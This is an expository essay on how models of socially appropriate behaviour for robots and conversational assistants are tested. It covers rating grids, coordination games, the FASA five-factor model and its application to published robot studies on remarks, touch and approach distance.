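# Testing models of socially appropriate behaviour on conversational assistants and social robots

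## What socially appropriate behaviour is and how models of it are tested

Social appropriateness is how fitting people judge a behaviour to be, given who does it, to whom, where and when. It matters equally to people who build social robots and people who build conversational assistants, because either can do its task correctly and still offend someone. Social robots are designed to seem able to understand and respond to human social behaviour. Conversational assistants, which range from voice assistants to chatbots, are software that helps people through written or spoken conversation.

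Suppose a robot waiter asks a couple who have finished their main course whether they would like to see the desserts. On most evenings, that is just what a waiter should do. If the couple are quietly arguing about whether to separate, the same question in the same friendly tone would be badly out of place. Ten minutes later, once the argument is over, it might come as a relief. A waiter who has served the couple for years could perhaps risk a quiet word where a new one could not. A stranger at the next table who leaned over to recommend a dessert would be intruding on any evening, because recommending desserts is not part of a fellow guest's role. And if the couple were arguing in their own kitchen, hardly anyone would expect a household robot to offer them a dessert menu.

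Researchers have staged a situation similar to the imaginary restaurant. *Signaling Human Intentions to Service Robots* (2025) reports a study in which 24 people took part in a coffee chat with a robot waiter simulated in augmented reality, and chose the words, gestures or glances they would use to signal to it while talking or listening. These participants wanted the robot to understand them. The quarrelling couple are harder to serve because neither of them is signalling anything to the waiter.

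Relationships and culture can matter as much as timing. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) retell a story by the philosopher Peter Railton about Martha, whose cancelled flight strands her overnight in Dallas. She phones an old college friend there without hesitating. The next morning she takes food from the friend's fridge but doesn't open the diaries on the guest-room shelf. If she had been stranded in Tokyo, she would have hesitated to phone a former classmate because she wouldn't have known how he would react to an unexpected call.

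### What the term covers

Behaviour can be socially inappropriate without being illegal, such as offering dessert to someone who is crying. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, describes a legal norm as an explicit, mandatory rule set by the state, with specified penalties. Social norms are vaguer and often unspoken, and usually nobody can tell when they began.

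Morality is harder to separate from social appropriateness. In Bicchieri's account, people follow moral norms whatever others do, but follow social norms only if others do too. Someone may be excused for not paying their dues because nobody else pays, but a soldier is not excused for an atrocity because fellow soldiers took part. An act can also be socially appropriate but morally wrong, as may be the case when a dinner guest doesn't object to the host's cruel remark about an absent friend. In *What is Social Appropriateness?*, Goldberg (2022) uses conflicts between what is appropriate and what is justified to argue that etiquette is not essential to morally good action, but denies that the two are wholly separate.

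Politeness is narrower than appropriateness. The robot's question was perfectly polite but still inappropriate. When a shelf is about to fall, it is entirely appropriate to shout a warning without any courtesy.

Personal preference is also distinct from what people judge appropriate. Someone quarrelling with their partner in a restaurant may welcome any interruption, even a waiter offering dessert, and still agree that waiters should leave quarrelling couples alone. Bicchieri points out that people tend to act on what they think their group approves of, even when they are personally indifferent or opposed.

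A social norm is a standard of conduct that enough members of a group follow and expect each other to follow. A sanction is any word or act that conveys social approval or disapproval, including praise, gossip and a raised eyebrow. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people keep up because of precedent, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate. Bicchieri distinguishes norms from conventions by who is worse off after a breach. Someone who breaks a convention, for example by greeting strangers in the wrong way, mostly embarrasses themselves, whereas someone who breaks a norm makes everyone else worse off and so gives them a reason to sanction. Leibo and colleagues relate the three ideas differently, saying that a norm exists wherever the members of a large group have a conventional pattern of approving or disapproving of some behaviour.

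Some norms are explicit, meaning that people can state them as rules. Others are implicit, meaning that people recognise instances but cannot state the norm exactly. The usual example is how close to stand to someone in conversation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) adds how loudly to talk. Engineers can write an explicit norm into a program, but they have no agreed wording to use for an implicit one.

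### Specifying a model and evaluating it

A model of socially appropriate behaviour is an account, precise enough to apply, of what makes conduct fitting or unfitting. Building a model and testing it are separate tasks. The builder must choose the model's inputs, such as the place, the time or people's tone of voice, and its output, which could be a score, a yes or no, or the robot's next action. The builder must also choose whose judgement the model should follow. A restaurant owner who wants to sell desserts, for example, may disagree with the guests about what is appropriate.

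A model is evaluated by comparing its output with evidence, and the choice of evidence can change the result. Suppose a robot waiter's model correctly classifies interrupting a quarrel as inappropriate, but the robot interrupts one anyway because it mistakes the low voices picked up by its microphones for ordinary talk. The model would match people's questionnaire answers about how waiters should behave, even though observers in the restaurant would see the robot behave badly. Researchers use several kinds of evidence, each of which would catch some of these failures and miss others.

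A case study, as the term is used here, examines whether a model accounts for an existing study or product. The FASA model names five factors that shape judgements of appropriateness, and its developers have applied it to published robot experiments in this way. A case study can show whether the model covers everything that mattered, but it is a weak test of prediction because the analyst already knows the outcome.

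Vignettes are short scenes, presented in words, pictures or film, that people judge. They are cheap, and they let a researcher change one detail, such as whether a couple is quarrelling, while keeping the rest the same. But a vignette that begins "a couple is quarrelling" supplies information that a robot would have to detect for itself, and researchers dispute how well judgements of vignettes predict reactions in real situations.

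In a thought experiment, researchers reason about an imagined situation instead of studying participants. Leibo and colleagues imagine a phone with two apps, "Tech Support" and "Comedy Writing Assistant", that run on the same language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to continue and produce text). Either app could do the other's work, but a joke that suits the comedy app is out of place in the support app because the user accepted a particular set of norms by choosing its icon. The example distinguishes what a system can do from what is appropriate for it to do. It cannot establish how many real users would be untroubled by a joke from the support app.

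Live studies observe people interacting with a machine in person. Giuliani, Petrick and colleagues, in *Comparing Task-Based and Socially Intelligent Behaviour in a Robot Bartender*, compared a robot that only handled drink orders with one that also behaved in a socially intelligent way. Filipi, Langedijk and Fischer (2025), in *Multilingual Participation in Accepting or Declining an Offer*, analysed how groups of German and Danish speakers answered a service robot that spoke only English. Live studies can reveal behaviour that researchers might not think to ask about in a questionnaire. When a Stanford University team sent a trash-can robot into a cafeteria, as Hsu (2015) reported in *Even Trash Can Robots Need Social Skills*, some people deliberately ignored it and one person kicked it. However, researchers have less control in live studies because many things vary at once, and the results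 are specific to one machine in one place.

A Wizard of Oz study is a live study in which a hidden person operates a robot or assistant that seems to act on its own. It lets researchers try out behaviour that no machine can yet produce. It cannot show that a machine could behave the same way without the operator, since the behaviour may depend on the operator's social sense.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems quickly and on equal terms. Benchmarks for everyday norms include Social-Chem-101, NormBank and EgoNormia. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, object that scoring against one predefined answer hides how much people differ. A system may also score high on items that may not resemble the situations it will meet in use.

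### The grid of behaviours and situations

Nearly all of these methods need a way to rate appropriateness numerically. The older of the two main techniques comes from Price and Bouffard's *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (1974). The researchers drew 15 ordinary acts, including talking, eating, kissing, belching and shouting, from detailed diaries that a group of students kept for a day. They paired each act with 15 situations, such as a class, a date, a church, an elevator and a job interview. 52 undergraduates rated all 225 pairings from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

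A small grid for the robot waiter shows what the crossing is for. The ratings below are invented.

| What the robot does | Relaxed couple, plates empty | Couple quarrelling | Guests late for a train | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers dessert | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Brings the bill unasked | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Keeps away from the table | 2 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who knew only the behaviour would have to guess 4 every time. So would someone who knew only the situation, though the true values run from 1 to 9. Statisticians write each cell as a sum:

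rating = overall average + effect of the behaviour + effect of the situation + interaction

The interaction is what remains after subtracting the other three terms. The two middle terms are zero in this table, so the interaction accounts for all the variation. It is +5 for keeping away from a quarrel and −3 for offering dessert during one. A robot that relied on a list of good and bad acts would fail here. So would a robot that only became more cautious in tense situations, because hanging back is the worst thing it can do when people have a train to catch.

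In real ratings, Price and Bouffard found that behaviours, situations and the interaction between them each explained a substantial share of the variation. Eating scored well above shouting overall, so knowing the behaviour alone tells us something about how appropriate it is. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023) repeated the study half a century later with 37 behaviours and the original 15 situations, and found that differences between raters mattered less than behaviour, situation and their interaction. Price (1974), in *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, also found a pattern in the interaction. He sorted situations and behaviours into four clusters each, and certain clusters of behaviour were appropriate only in certain clusters of situation.

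Strimling and colleagues used the newer ratings to test how well language models predict the average American answer across all 555 pairings. Among the individual ratings they report, reading scores 7.89 in class and 6.43 in church, but 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk. Most people would call the sidewalk the least strict of those three places, so strictness alone cannot explain the order.

A grid of ratings goes out of date, and it reflects the views of the people who filled it in. The 2023 repetition found that Americans now think worse of loud, aggressive or space-consuming behaviour than they did fifty years ago. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) collected ratings of 15 behaviours in 10 situations from 25,422 people in 90 societies. It reports differences between societies and a general loosening of norms over twenty years, though not for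 the most vulgar and inconsiderate acts. The cells also contain rather little detail for a robot to use. "Kiss at the movies" does not specify who kisses whom, and the couple's evening depended on details of that sort.

### Paying people to guess the common answer

A rating on the 0 to 9 scale might reflect a shared standard or only the rater's own taste. Strimling and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that each rating is mostly a person's estimate of what the culture accepts. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, had already built a task that does not depend on that assumption, because it pays people to report the shared standard.

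Krupka and Weber gave 199 people descriptions of someone facing a choice. In the practice example, a person finds a wallet in a coffee shop and can take it, ask around, leave it alone or hand it to the manager. Participants rated every option on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", scored as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Everyone received $7 for turning up. At the end, the experimenter drew one option at random, and whoever had given the most common rating for it in that session earned a further $5 or $10, depending on the site. This rewarded participants for predicting other people's ratings, so their own opinions were useful only as a clue to those ratings. The scale had no neutral step because participants trying to match each other might have settled on it.

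In the main scenarios, one of two strangers decides how to divide $10 between them. In one version the decider starts with all the money and may give some away. In the other each person starts with $5 and the decider may give or take money. A final split of $8 for the decider and $2 for the other person scored −0.44 when the decider gave $2 and −0.67 when the decider took $3. The most common answer moved from "somewhat" to "very" inappropriate although the final split was the same, so people were judging the act and not just its result.

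Krupka and Weber then asked whether such scores predict what other people do when real money is at stake. They assumed that a person choosing an action *a* weighs

u(*a*) = V(π(*a*)) + γN(*a*)

where π(*a*) is the money the action brings, V the value the person puts on that money, N(*a*) the appropriateness score from the rating task, and γ how much the person cares about norms. Fitted to the choices of people who had not done the ratings, the formula accounted well for the way sharing changed from one version of the game to another. It put the price of behaving appropriately rather than inappropriately at roughly $5. That is stronger support than agreement among raters, since the scores had to predict conduct.

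A follow-up also titled *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that the scores are much the same whether the respondent is the decider, the recipient or a bystander. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) gave 2,658 people in Britain and the United States a version of the task in which language models divide the money on someone's behalf.

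The drawback of the payment is that participants who think the majority view is wrong earn more by reporting that view than their own. If everyone misjudges what the others think, the task records the shared mistake. Grid ratings preserve disagreement, but researchers must look at the spread behind each average to see it, because a mean of 4.5 can come from people who all give moderate ratings or from two groups with opposing views.

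Researchers who build models of appropriateness often take one of three approaches. Some list the factors that shape a judgement, some write norms as rules, and some train systems on people's ratings. Researchers disagree about whether people judge machines by the norms they apply to each other, and whether vignettes and thought experiments predict real encounters. They also disagree about whether a system that can identify appropriate behaviour will also behave appropriately, and whether machines should follow social norms at all and, if so, whose.

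## The view that appropriateness can be broken into factors

The FASA model is meant to list the details that a grid of ratings leaves out and a designer ought to consider, such as how well two people know each other and what people in their town are used to. Bellon, Eyssel and colleagues (2022), in *Theory and Practice of Sociosensitive and Socioactive Systems*, sort the influences on appropriateness into five factors: the type of action, the situation, the individuals involved, the relations between them, and the customs that apply. They use "sociosensitive" and "socioactive" to describe machines that detect socially appropriate behaviour or carry it out.

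Bellon and colleagues begin by noting that most people can judge what is appropriate without explicit rules, and that they usually put things right quickly when they misjudge. They doubt that anyone could turn this skill into a universal set of instructions. Even between people, general rules don't settle how fast to approach someone or which greeting to use. But judgements of appropriateness are not arbitrary, and the same considerations keep coming up. The right distance for a conversation may differ between two countries, or two families, but in both it depends on how well the speakers know each other. A list of such considerations could therefore be useful in many places where a list of correct behaviours would fail.

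### The poliTE project

The model came out of poliTE, a project at Bielefeld University and the University of Siegen funded by Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research. The researchers asked whether technical systems can, and should, interact in a socially appropriate way. They searched literature databases, journals and conference proceedings, surveyed specialists and non-specialists, and compiled about 5,000 publications in a public database. In a second phase, they sorted this material and looked for theories about people that might also apply to machines.

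The theories that Bellon and colleagues found disagree about what appropriateness is. In the sociologist Erving Goffman's work, it depends on what people take the situation to be. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who studied politeness in language, explained it as saving face, or protecting each other's public self-image. Game theorists treat it as a way of coordinating, for example so that two people don't collide in a revolving door. Bellon and colleagues concluded that no universal definition is possible. They sorted the influences that seemed to matter most often and most urgently into five groups, rather than choosing one theory.

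This breadth is the model's main strength, because the model is unlikely to omit an influence that sociologists, linguists and psychologists all write about. However, how much has been written about an influence is a poor guide to how large its effect is, and much of this literature is about how people interact with each other. Wullenkord, Bellon and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Social appropriateness in HMI*, a journal article on the model, that it remains unclear whether findings about human interaction apply to machines.

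The poliTE project also had to choose whether people's or robots' needs come first. The robotics researcher Kerstin Dautenhahn distinguishes two paradigms. In the caretaker paradigm, people look after robots as if they were artificial creatures and try to recognise what the robot needs. In the assistant or companion paradigm, the robot has to recognise what people need, much as a butler would. The poliTE researchers chose the second, so the machine has to adapt to the person. They did not build their model to judge how people treat robots, such as whether kicking a trash-can robot is bad behaviour.

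### The five factors

Each factor has sub-factors, which Bellon and colleagues call factor criteria, and each criterion comes with questions for the designer.

| Factor | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Type of action, conduct, behaviour or task | Time; role identities; intention; consequences |
| Situational context | Place and time; framing; media-based and performative mediation; participants |
| Individual specifics | Personal evaluation structures; personal characteristics; individual shaping of social roles |
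| Relations between interacting agents | Familiarity and relationship aspects; intention; context |
| Standards of customary practice | Habitus; values and social norms; regulative norms |

The type of action covers what someone does, when, in what role, with what aim and with what results. It includes omissions, so guests can judge a waiter for never bringing the bill. The results need particular care when the actor is a machine, because an assistant's help may be prompt and courteous but leave a person less capable if it takes over a task they need to practise to stay good at.

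Situational context covers where and when something happens, who is present, the medium through which they interact, and framing, which is what the participants take themselves to be doing. A room full of people in black, crying, could be a funeral, a scene in a play or a subculture's ritual, and condolences would suit only the funeral. Situational context also includes culture, as part of place. Bellon and colleagues describe software characters, designed by Mascarenhas and colleagues, that take culture into account by scoring how much one character matters to another. In their example, a character called Paul needs somewhere to sleep and is in a bar with John. Paul's program estimates that John grants Paul 20 points for being a person and 5 for belonging to the same group. Asking to sleep at John's place requires 60 points and asking the way to a hotel requires 10, so Paul, with 25, asks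 the way. To represent a more collectivist culture, the designers would widen the gap between insiders and outsiders.

Individual specifics are a person's tastes and prejudices, lasting traits such as shyness, passing states such as tiredness, and their own way of being a parent or a boss. Even a smell can make a difference, as in an experiment the book cites in which people who had been smelling hedione, a synthetic scent, sanctioned their partners' behaviour in economic games more than other people did. The machine example is a driving assistant, which one driver may welcome and another may find intrusive or even disempowering, depending on personality.

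The relations between interacting agents include how well they know each other, who has power over whom, what each wants from the other, and whether they agree about what kind of interaction it is. German law recognises such relations by letting certain people close to an accused person refuse to testify. Fairly formal behaviour can be enough for a service robot but would be wrong for a companion robot, whose user may expect it to act like an old acquaintance. Until robots are an ordinary part of life, they may also have to explain their actions more than a person would.

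Standards of customary practice range from the habits of one small group to regulative norms that apply to everyone and that people can defend on ethical grounds, such as the protection of dignity. One volleyball team may not mind if players turn up 15 minutes late, while another may fine players €5 if they get a yellow card for arguing with the referee. A robot for training diplomats might have to account for how table manners differ between social circles, but most other robots could ignore these differences.

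The last factor changes what "appropriate" means. Bellon and colleagues count any action that violates a justified ethical norm as socially inappropriate, even if local custom accepts it. A dinner guest who lets the host's cruel remark pass may therefore be behaving inappropriately, even if everyone at the table approves. This definition makes the model harder to compare with ratings, because raters could all agree that an act is acceptable and still be wrong under it.

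### From a measurement to a factor

No sensor can measure familiarity or framing directly. Microphones and cameras pick up observables, such as the loudness of a voice, the distance between two people or the clothes they are wearing. An observable becomes an indicator when a person or a program interprets it as a sign of something, without any change to the data. For example, a reading of 19 °C indicates a comfortable room on a thermostat but water far from boiling on a kettle.

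Voice volume is the example that Bellon and colleagues give for conversation. On its own, they point out, it means nothing and cannot guide action. In the restaurant with the quarrelling couple, the steps might go like this:

1. The robot waiter's microphones register two people speaking quietly. This is an observable.
2. The program reads the quietness, in a room where others are chatting loudly, as a sign that the couple want privacy. The observable is now an indicator.
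3. The indicator is evidence for a criterion, in this case framing: the couple are having a private talk and not just a meal.
4. Framing is part of the situational context, so that factor now weighs against offering dessert.

In a library, the same quiet speech would not be evidence of a private talk, because everyone there speaks quietly. The program therefore needs information about the situation at step 2, but it doesn't finish working out the situation until step 4. People seem to interpret the loudness and the situation together, using each guess to correct the other. A designer who fixes the order of the steps has to supply the missing context, perhaps by telling the robot in advance that it works in a restaurant.

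An observer can also assign evidence to the wrong factor. Bellon and colleagues describe two acquaintances who meet by chance in town, one of whom keeps checking the time. The other may conclude that this person is in a hurry, which treats the behaviour as evidence about the present situation. Or they may conclude that the person is simply fidgety, which treats it as evidence about character, and so keep them talking. Better sensors wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the observer already saw the behaviour clearly.

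Their main example of the factors working together is a queue in a shop. The customer in front of you picks up their groceries and walks out without paying. This looks wrong at first, because customary practice in a shop (the situation) is to pay for what you take (the type of action). But the cashiers and security staff don't protest. Perhaps the customer owns the shop or works there, which would involve individual specifics and relations between the people present. Or perhaps the shop lets trusted regulars run up a tab, in which case the explanation is a local custom together with who this customer is.

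One fact about the customer can thus reverse the verdict while everything visible stays the same. Bellon and colleagues conclude that the factors depend on each other, and that any one of them may be decisive in a particular case. But the staff's silence would also fit a theft that nobody noticed. To choose between the owner, the regular and the thief, an observer needs some idea of how common each is and how likely the staff would be to stay silent in each case. The five factors help the observer think of these possibilities but not rank them.

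### Can a robot give a tip?

Bellon and colleagues use tipping to show how much a machine would need for even a small social act, leaving aside whether anyone should build a robot that tips. For most adults in a country with a service industry, the word "tip" brings to mind a restaurant with guests, a waiter, tables and cutlery, and a script in which people order, eat and pay. An engineer would have to give a machine the equivalent, and they split this job into five tasks.

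The first is to teach the system the concept. A tip, a price and a bribe are all payments, and all three can involve the same banknote passing between the same two people. They differ in what the money is for and how the two people relate to each other, which the model classes as intention and relationship.

The second is to give the system the right sequence of actions. Bellon and colleagues distinguish between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something, and tipping requires both. A robot might know that guests in this restaurant leave 10 per cent but still tip badly, by counting out the coins aloud or trying to hand them to a waiter whose hands are full.

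The third and fourth tasks concern perception. The robot needs sensors to recognise a tipping situation, and it needs to know which observable signs show when and where a tip is appropriate. A bill on a saucer may be good evidence, but it isn't sufficient, since the bill may already include service or the person who brought it may be the owner.

The fifth is to teach the system how tipping differs between cultures, so that it doesn't take the habits of one country into another.

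The knowledge part of this list has become much easier since the book came out. Strimling and colleagues found that language models predict average American ratings of everyday behaviour better than individual people do, and the models' training text includes a great deal about tipping. This helps with the concept and with cultural differences, but less with noticing details of the immediate situation, such as that the waiter's hands are full.

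### A model without an output

Bellon and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they acknowledge that they may need to add further layers of sub-criteria. They drew the divisions for practical purposes and admit that others could draw them differently. Strictly speaking, only an action can be appropriate or inappropriate, so all the other factors could go under the first. Time could be a factor of its own, but they made it a criterion because they think the moment matters only for what it reveals about something else, such as the situation. Time and intention each belong to two factors, which they take as a sign that the factors are closely connected.

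They also say that human judgement doesn't move step by step from observables to factors. People pick up meaning diffusely, sometimes before they are aware of it, and can interpret the same cue differently on different occasions. Because engineers would have to simplify this process considerably, evidence that people don't reason in these steps doesn't count against the model. However, people's skill at judging social situations isn't evidence that the steps would work in a machine.

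The harder problem is that the model, taken as a specification, is unfinished. Consider a robot waiter that has served the quarrelling couple every week for three years. Familiarity is a reason to risk a quiet word, and the quarrel is a reason to stay away. A designer who works through the five factors will find both considerations, and will then need several things that the model doesn't include:

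- weights, to compare three years of acquaintance with one bad evening;
- thresholds, to fix how quiet the voices must be before they count as a sign of a private talk;
- a rule for cases in which the factors point in opposite directions;
- an output, such as a score or an instruction to approach, that someone could compare with what guests actually think.

Bellon and colleagues come closest to a rule for conflicts between factors with a rule of thumb about norms. They suggest that designers should always respect ethical norms, institutional norms such as laws, and the unwritten norms without which the interaction would break down, while a group's finer customs matter only in some applications. This advice is sensible, but it ranks norms within the fifth factor and doesn't rank that factor against the other four. It wouldn't help the waiter decide whether to approach the table, since neither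 choice breaks a law.

Estimating the weights alone would be a large undertaking. The grid of behaviours and situations has two influences and one interaction between them. Five influences have ten possible interactions between pairs and sixteen more among three, four or all five. Bellon and colleagues represent these "complex interdependencies" with circular arrows in their diagram. Someone who wanted to predict ratings would have to find out which of these 26 interactions matter, in which direction and by how much.

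Because the model has no output, it also can't be contradicted by any result. Familiarity can explain why guests like the waiter's quiet word, the situation can explain why they hate it, and a new criterion can be added if neither seems right. Mascarenhas and colleagues' model is much cruder, giving Paul 20 points for being a person, but it makes a definite prediction. If John would gladly have offered the sofa to someone with 25 points, the threshold of 60 was wrong and the designers can lower it.

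Bellon and colleagues reply to this directly near the start of the book, where they offer the model as a "heuristic checklist" and not a specification. They say outright that the book does not set out which behaviours are appropriate in which situations, or how fast a robot should approach a person. A designer goes through the criteria and decides which ones matter for the planned machine and which are negligible. To make this easier, the model is also arranged as tree diagrams that can be read in either direction. A designer whose robot can detect only movement can start from movement and look up the criteria it might bear on, while one who already knows that familiarity will matter can start there and look up what the robot would have to sense.

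The reply is fair, and it answers the complaint about missing weights, since nobody expects a checklist to make the decision. But it makes completeness more important, because a checklist is meant to stop people from forgetting things. The opposite worry is that a list on which almost anything might be relevant could leave a design team with dozens of questions and no idea where to start.

The model's developers have taken it further mainly by applying it to six published studies and products and one imagined robot, and by discussing its strengths, limits and ethics in the article by Wullenkord and colleagues. Three of the developers, Gransche, Bellon and Nähr-Wagener, also collected work on appropriateness and artificial systems in *Technik sozialisieren? / Technology Socialisation?*, a book in a series on the philosophy of technology. In the book, they hope that design projects will adopt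 the model and that typical combinations of observables, criteria and factors will emerge from this use, which would begin to supply the missing weights.

A checklist of factors can be tested even if it cannot be used to predict ratings. Researchers could give twenty design teams the same brief for a robot waiter, give ten of them the five factors as well, and have restaurant guests judge the results. If the teams with the list produced robots that offended fewer people, the model would be useful as a design aid.

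## How the five-factor model fares on case studies and a thought experiment

Bellon and colleagues applied their five factors to six existing cases and one imaginary robot. Five of the cases are experiments with robots or animated characters, and the sixth is Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant that annoyed people by interrupting them. In each case, they named the factors that seemed to explain the findings. The original papers are worth checking because their findings don't always match these explanations.

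### What a robot says, and to whom

For *A Robot Barista Comments on its Clients*, Hedaoo, Williams and colleagues (2019) filmed two actors ordering coffee from a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The actors played people meeting in a café for a first date, a job interview or a talk about sharing a flat. After they ordered and exchanged a line or two, the robot remarked on them. The researchers combined 24 remarks with the three kinds of meeting and four ways the meeting could be going, which made 288 videos. Online, 4,608 people in the United States watched the videos and rated the robot on five-point scales for politeness, consideration, appropriateness and respect for privacy.

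The remarks differed in tone, in whom the robot addressed, and in how it seemed to have got its information. For example, the robot could tell a couple that they look happy just by observing their body language, but it would need to search a database to tell one guest that the other has a clean criminal record. Ordinary café talk, such as asking for a stamp card, served as a comparison.

The table lists the effect sizes that Hedaoo and colleagues report for two of the four scales, where a larger number means a stronger influence on the ratings. It also shows the factor under which the model's developers place each influence.

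| What varied | Appropriateness | Privacy | Factor named by Bellon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of the remark | 0.109 | 0.024 | Type of action |
| Source of the robot's information | 0.095 | 0.225 | Standards of customary practice |
| Person addressed | 0.047 | 0.121 | None |
| Kind of meeting | 0.031 | 0.001 | Individual specifics; relations |
| Whether the meeting was going well | none | none | Individual specifics |

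People found the robot's friendly remarks more appropriate than its unfriendly ones, wherever it got its information. They minded least when it read their body language, and disliked it looking them up in databases or listening to their conversation. They also found its remarks more appropriate between prospective flatmates than on a date or in an interview.

Bellon and colleagues find that all five factors matter here, counting the café itself as situational context. They say that individual specifics and the relations between the people involved were particularly influential, because the ratings depended on roles, familiarity and mood. However, the two strongest influences in the study belong to the other three factors. The kind of meeting, the nearest thing to a role, had a small effect on appropriateness. The mood of the meeting had no effect on appropriateness, although it slightly affected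 how considerate the robot seemed.

The experiment didn't vary how well the robot knew its guests, so it didn't test familiarity. One participant in a smaller follow-up suggested that the remarks would be more acceptable from a robot that had a history with the guests or worked alongside them. This matches what the model predicts for a waiter who has served the same couple for three years, but one person's guess is weak evidence.

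In the follow-up, 20 people each played one of the guests, speaking a single line opposite an actor and the robot. Tone again affected their ratings of appropriateness. The source of the information now affected only politeness, and neither the kind of meeting nor its mood made a significant difference, though 20 people are too few to rule out a small one. The effect sizes printed for tone and source match the online ones to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error, so the significance tests are a better guide to which effects replicated. The researchers wanted the next study to take place in a working café. Kiraga, Samsel and Indurkhya (2023) later put a remotely operated Nao beside the counter in two Polish cafés, as assistant to a human barista, and watched how customers behaved.

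A family is harder for a robot to address than the barista's guests, who came in pairs of equals, because speech that pleases a six-year-old may bore or irritate the adults. In *Who Should Robots Adapt to within a Multi-Party Interaction*, a two-page report, Mussakhojayeva, Zhanbyrtayev and colleagues (2016) had a Nao robot introduce itself to mixed groups of children, parents and unrelated adults, and adapt its way of speaking to either the children or the adults. As Bellon and colleagues summarise the results, the children liked the robot whatever it said, and parents liked it better when it adapted to their children. The unrelated adults thought it should adapt to adults in places such as banks and hospitals, while parents wanted it to adapt to their children everywhere. *Adaptive Strategies for Multi-party Interactions with Robots in Public Spaces* (Mussakhojayeva, Kalidolda and Sandygulova,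 2017) describes a study in a shopping mall whose results also depended on people's relationship to a child and whether they were parents.

The explanation here is that role identities, a criterion within the type of action, mattered most, and that the situation mattered less because being a parent overrode it. This fits the reported pattern well and is a good example of the kind of interaction that the grid of ratings captures, because the place changed one group's answers but not the other's. But being a parent could just as well go under individual specifics, which include a person's own way of being a parent, or under the relations between the people present. A robot in a bank, facing a mother, her son and an impatient man behind them in the queue, could use the model to predict that the mother and the man are likely to disagree, but not to decide whom to please.

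### Touch, distance and timing

Most norms of physical interaction are implicit, and a list of factors might be most useful to an engineer here. In *That Robot Touch that Means so Much*, Hoffmann (2017) ran four studies on touch between people and robots. In the first, interviewees looked at photographs of people and robots touching, then coloured 24 regions of a body chart green, yellow or red according to whether they would accept a touch there. They were more willing to be touched on the legs, shoulders and back by a robot than by a human stranger. In an online survey, respondents rated touch on 16 body parts using a five-point scale. The 84 people included in the analysis also found touch from robots more acceptable than touch from strangers, but this time on the forehead, face and foot.

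The difference was in the same direction as in the interviews, but the places on the body were not the same. In the interviews, touch to the face was red on average for both robots and strangers. Hoffmann suggests that the changes in scale and body chart may explain the discrepancy. Programming a robot with either map would be unwise.

Who started the touch, and why, made a larger difference in the survey. People rated touching a robot for a practical reason at about 4.7 out of 5, and a robot touching them for a practical reason at about 3.4. Affectionate touch scored about 3.3 when the person started it and 3.1 when the robot did. Small robots scored higher than tall ones, and pet-like robots higher than humanlike ones.

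Bellon and colleagues attribute the difference between robots and strangers to two factors. The first is relations, since people seem to apply the criterion of familiarity less strictly to robots. The second is customary practice, since the norm against touching strangers seems to apply less to robots. Hoffmann instead attributes the difference to robots not being living creatures with feelings or ulterior motives. In the model, this explanation falls under intention, a factor the model's developers leave out of this case.

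They also report that touch became less appropriate the larger and more mechanical the robot looked. They attribute this to individual specifics, because the effect depends on how each person evaluates what they see. The survey supports the claim about size, but it found no difference between machinelike and humanlike robots, which scored 3.26 and 3.27 when the robot started the touch.

The same dissertation contains better evidence for individual specifics. Hoffmann used eight facts about each respondent, including their attitudes to being touched and to robots, to predict how far they would accept affectionate touch from a robot. These explained 47 per cent of the variation between people. With eight predictors and only 84 respondents, a new sample would probably give a lower figure, but the result is still strong and gives an example of a criterion that has been measured. Negative attitudes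 to emotion in dealings with robots provided most of the predictive power, while the respondent's sex and technical expertise added very little.

Bellon and colleagues advise, based on the touch case, that people should be the ones to start any touch, for instance with a handshake. In Hoffmann's last study, a robot touched people in a laboratory. Hoffmann and her co-author Nicole Krämer say in Science Focus' *Future counsellor robots could comfort humans with a simple pat* that a light tap on the hand led to better feelings and more compliance with the robot's request. People could prefer to start a touch themselves and still enjoy a robot's tap, so the advice may be safe, but it is stricter than these results require.

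The hallway study measured distances with a laser instead of collecting ratings. For a planned hospital transport robot, Lauckner, Kobiela and Manzey (2014), in *‘Hey robot, please step back!’*, built a mock corridor 2.9 metres wide in a laboratory at Bosch and tested 35 people. In some trials, participants used a gamepad to drive the robot, a white box about a metre tall, straight towards themselves and stopped it as soon as they began to feel uncomfortable. In others it drove past, and they stood as near its path as they could without discomfort. On average they stopped it 0.77 metres in front of them and let it pass 0.40 metres to the side.

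Bellon and colleagues round the first figure to 0.8 metres and add that, because people vary, a robot should keep 1.1 metres away in front and 0.6 metres to the side at a first meeting. Those recommendations don't appear in the 2014 paper, but its figures show why a margin is sensible. The distances in front had a standard deviation of about 0.275 metres. If they followed a bell curve, a robot that stopped at the average distance would come too close for half of people, while one that stopped at 1.1 metres would suit nearly nine in ten. At the side, where the standard deviation was 0.125 metres, 0.6 metres would suit about nineteen in twenty.

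The retelling also includes results that are harder to reconcile with the source: a significant effect of speed, a smaller sideways distance for a humanlike design, and no effect of the robot's autonomy. Lauckner and colleagues tested a single robot, controlled by the participants, at 0.6 and 0.8 metres per second. They found no significant effect of speed, but thought the two speeds might be too close together to show one. The additional results may come from other work on the same robot.

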